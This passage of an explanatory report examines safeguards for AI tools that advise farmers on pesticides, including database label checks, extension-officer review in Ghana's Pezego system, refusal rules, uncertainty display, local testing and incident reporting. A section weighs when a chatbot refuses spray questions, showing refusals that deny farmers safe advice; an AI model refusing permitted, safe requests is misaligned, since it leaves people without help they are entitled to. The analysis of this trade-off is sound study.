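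The draft rules on advisers' jobs and pay apply only to strategic advice, so they don't cover a dealer who advises a farmer to spray this week, which is the kind of decision most decision-support systems inform. They would also do little about a biased app, because its owner can sell more fungicide by lowering the threshold for a warning, without paying anyone a commission. To prevent this, a regulator would need to know who sets the threshold and how often the warnings are false alarms.

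Farmers can still find independent advice. According to the *Guide de lecture conseil PPP* (2026) from Certipaq, a certification body, advisers can choose a stricter standard that requires independence from sellers of any farm input or spraying equipment.

### Which safeguards stop which mistakes?

No single safeguard deals with every kind of bad advice, and each one makes a tool slower, more expensive or less widely available.

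| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting answers to registered products and labels | Banned products, wrong crops and wrong doses | Keeping a database current; no answer for some crops |
| Expert review before sending | Mistakes that need local knowledge to spot | Staff time and a wait for the farmer |
| Refusal or referral | Guesses based on too little information | Some good answers |
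| Showing uncertainty | Too much trust in a doubtful answer | Testing, and advice that is harder to understand |
| Local validation | Models that don't suit the region | Several seasons of records |
| Trying the advice on a small area | Fast damage to the whole crop | A delay, often of several days |
| Incident reporting | The same mistake on more farms | Staff time; the first farmer still loses |

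The first two have the best evidence, much of it from Pezego, the Ghanaian advice system.

### Label checks and expert review in Ghana

In Pezego, a farmer reports a pest problem. The software looks up suitable pesticides in a database, and a language model drafts the advice. A second step checks that the products are registered and that the dose and growth stage are right. A local extension officer approves or edits the draft before the farmer sees it.

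The tests in *Pezego-HITL* show how much time the automatic safeguards take. The table gives the results with gpt-5.4-nano on the simulated cases described earlier.

| Version | Usefulness score (out of 1) | Time within which 95% of answers were ready |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.78 | 8.4 seconds |
| With a search of text documents | 0.84 | 12.1 seconds |
| With a search of a pesticide database | 0.88 | 14.8 seconds |
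| With the database and an automatic check | 0.90 | 28.6 seconds |
| Full system, which also reuses approved answers | 0.95 | 12.9 seconds |

Switching from text documents to the database brought the largest gain in compliance with the pesticide rules and added less than three seconds to the wait. Of all the safeguards, it probably offers the most benefit for the added time. It can't correct a wrong diagnosis, though, because a product can be legal on the crop and still do nothing against the disease. The automatic check brought a smaller gain and nearly doubled the wait. The wait is still short if the phone connection holds, but officers and farmers both named poor mobile coverage as a major problem.

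The full system is faster because it reused earlier answers in 59.6% of cases. It does this only when the crop, pest and growth stage match. It then calculates:

*similarity = 0.6 × match in location + 0.4 × match in the description of the damage*

If the result is at least 0.83, the farmer gets the earlier answer. When the locations match perfectly, scoring 1, the descriptions need to score only 0.575. A lightly damaged field and a badly damaged one nearby might therefore get the same advice. Reuse can also spread a mistake that an officer overlooked, and following an approved answer can become illegal when a product it recommends loses its registration. Checking every reused answer against the current database would reduce this legal risk.

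The simulated results come from software alone, so they don't show what the extension officers added. The officers' review of 135 drafts during training sessions is better evidence of that. They approved 102 drafts without changes, made trivial edits to 14, and changed an average of 38% of the words in the other 19. Nine of those 19 needed better safety instructions, such as advice on protective clothing.

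This suggests that review is useful, but the study treated the officers' decisions as correct, so it can't show how many mistakes they missed. If 14% of drafts needed changes and officers caught 80% of those, almost 3% of farmers would still get a faulty answer. Researchers could measure how many mistakes officers miss by planting known errors among the drafts. In a survey, 14 of 30 officers agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes. The paper misreports this as mistakes in "nearly half of the cases".

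Expert review is also hard to expand. Each officer supports about 1,480 farmers on average, although the number varies widely. If each farmer sent two reports a season and each review took five minutes, an officer would spend about 247 hours a season on reviews. Letting reused answers skip review would reduce that to about 100 hours, but fewer farmers would get advice that an officer had checked for their own field.

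The study doesn't report how long farmers waited for an officer's approval. Before Pezego, only 13% of officers usually gave advice within two hours, and another 70% took up to a day. A day's wait may be fine for a slow disease but too long when a farmer needs to apply a protectant fungicide against late blight. A service could immediately send urgent advice that has been checked against the product label, and have officers review only advice on unusual mixtures, rare diseases and large areas.

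Three of the eight researchers work for a company, Mutus Tech, though the team declared no competing interests. The only evidence that Pezego saved crops is the impressions of farmers and officers, and the study had no comparison group.

### When should a tool refuse to answer?

A tool should prompt the farmer for missing information before it recommends a pesticide. If the crop, the country or the time until harvest is still unknown, it should refuse to give a dose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose similar rules in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*. Their chatbot would first identify risky questions, then search for evidence and check whether there was enough. If there wasn't, it would refuse to answer or refer the farmer to a person. It would also never recommend an off-label dose or an unclear mixture, or give a definite diagnosis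 from text alone.

These rules could have prevented the loss of Wu's sesame, but Li and colleagues haven't tested them. Refusing to answer can also do harm. Suppose a chatbot would give dangerous answers to 15 of 100 spray questions, and it refuses the 20 it is least sure about. If nine of those 20 answers would have been dangerous, the chatbot still gives six dangerous answers, and 11 farmers lose safe advice.

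Whether this is an improvement depends on what those 20 farmers do next. In the Pezego survey, 24 of 36 farmers said they used to buy pesticides from a local shop without advice. A refusal containing only the words "consult an expert" could send farmers back to a local shop. A more useful refusal would include the number of an advice line and a few safe steps to take in the meantime, such as checking more plants.

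Showing uncertainty is a milder option. A system could display "about four in ten fields like this one will have a damaging epidemic" instead of "spray now". A grower with a valuable crop could then spray at a lower predicted risk than a neighbour with a less valuable one. The prediction has to be accurate, which developers can test by checking whether about 40% of the fields given a 40% risk had an epidemic. The percentage in a photo app often hasn't passed such a test. Some farmers may also find probabilities confusing, and it is unclear whether showing them leads to better spraying decisions.

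### How much local testing is enough?

Under the IPM Decisions terms, users should gain experience first, but one farm gains experience slowly. Suppose damaging epidemics come in 20% of seasons and a bad system misses half of them. The chance of seeing no miss is then 90% in any one season and 59% over five. Most farmers would conclude after five years that the system was safe. They would also need to leave a strip unsprayed each year, because otherwise their usual sprays would hide the misses.

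Farms can test a system much faster by sharing results. If ten farms tested the same system for five seasons, and were far enough apart for their results to be independent, the chance of seeing no miss would fall to about 0.5%. Ramsden and colleagues encourage farmer groups and research organisations to run such tests and share the results. For some models, the platform can also show the previous year's forecast, which a farmer can compare with what happened in the field.

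Testing the advice on a small area first would have saved most of Wu's sesame, but a small test won't reveal excess residues or growing resistance, and it is too slow for urgent sprays. A potato grower who waits three days to see how a test strip reacts may let late blight into the rest of the field.

### Learning from mistakes

Pesticide companies in the EU must tell the authorities if they learn that an approved product may have unacceptable harmful effects. Makers of farm advice software have no similar general duty. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but this doesn't cover the maker of an ordinary app that advises on spraying.

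A reporting system would need to record the question, the full answer, the software version and what the farmer actually sprayed. Without these details, investigators can't tell a bad recommendation from a mistake in the field. Li and colleagues propose a log of risky questions, refusals and the results of expert reviews. Such a log would raise privacy concerns because it could reveal where a farmer works and whether they broke pesticide law. Farmers might also hide their mistakes if a report could lead to a fine, so an independent body that removes names would probably receive more reports.

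The main benefit would be faster warnings. If one farmer reported dead sesame, the provider could search its records for everyone who had received a similar plan and warn those who hadn't sprayed yet.
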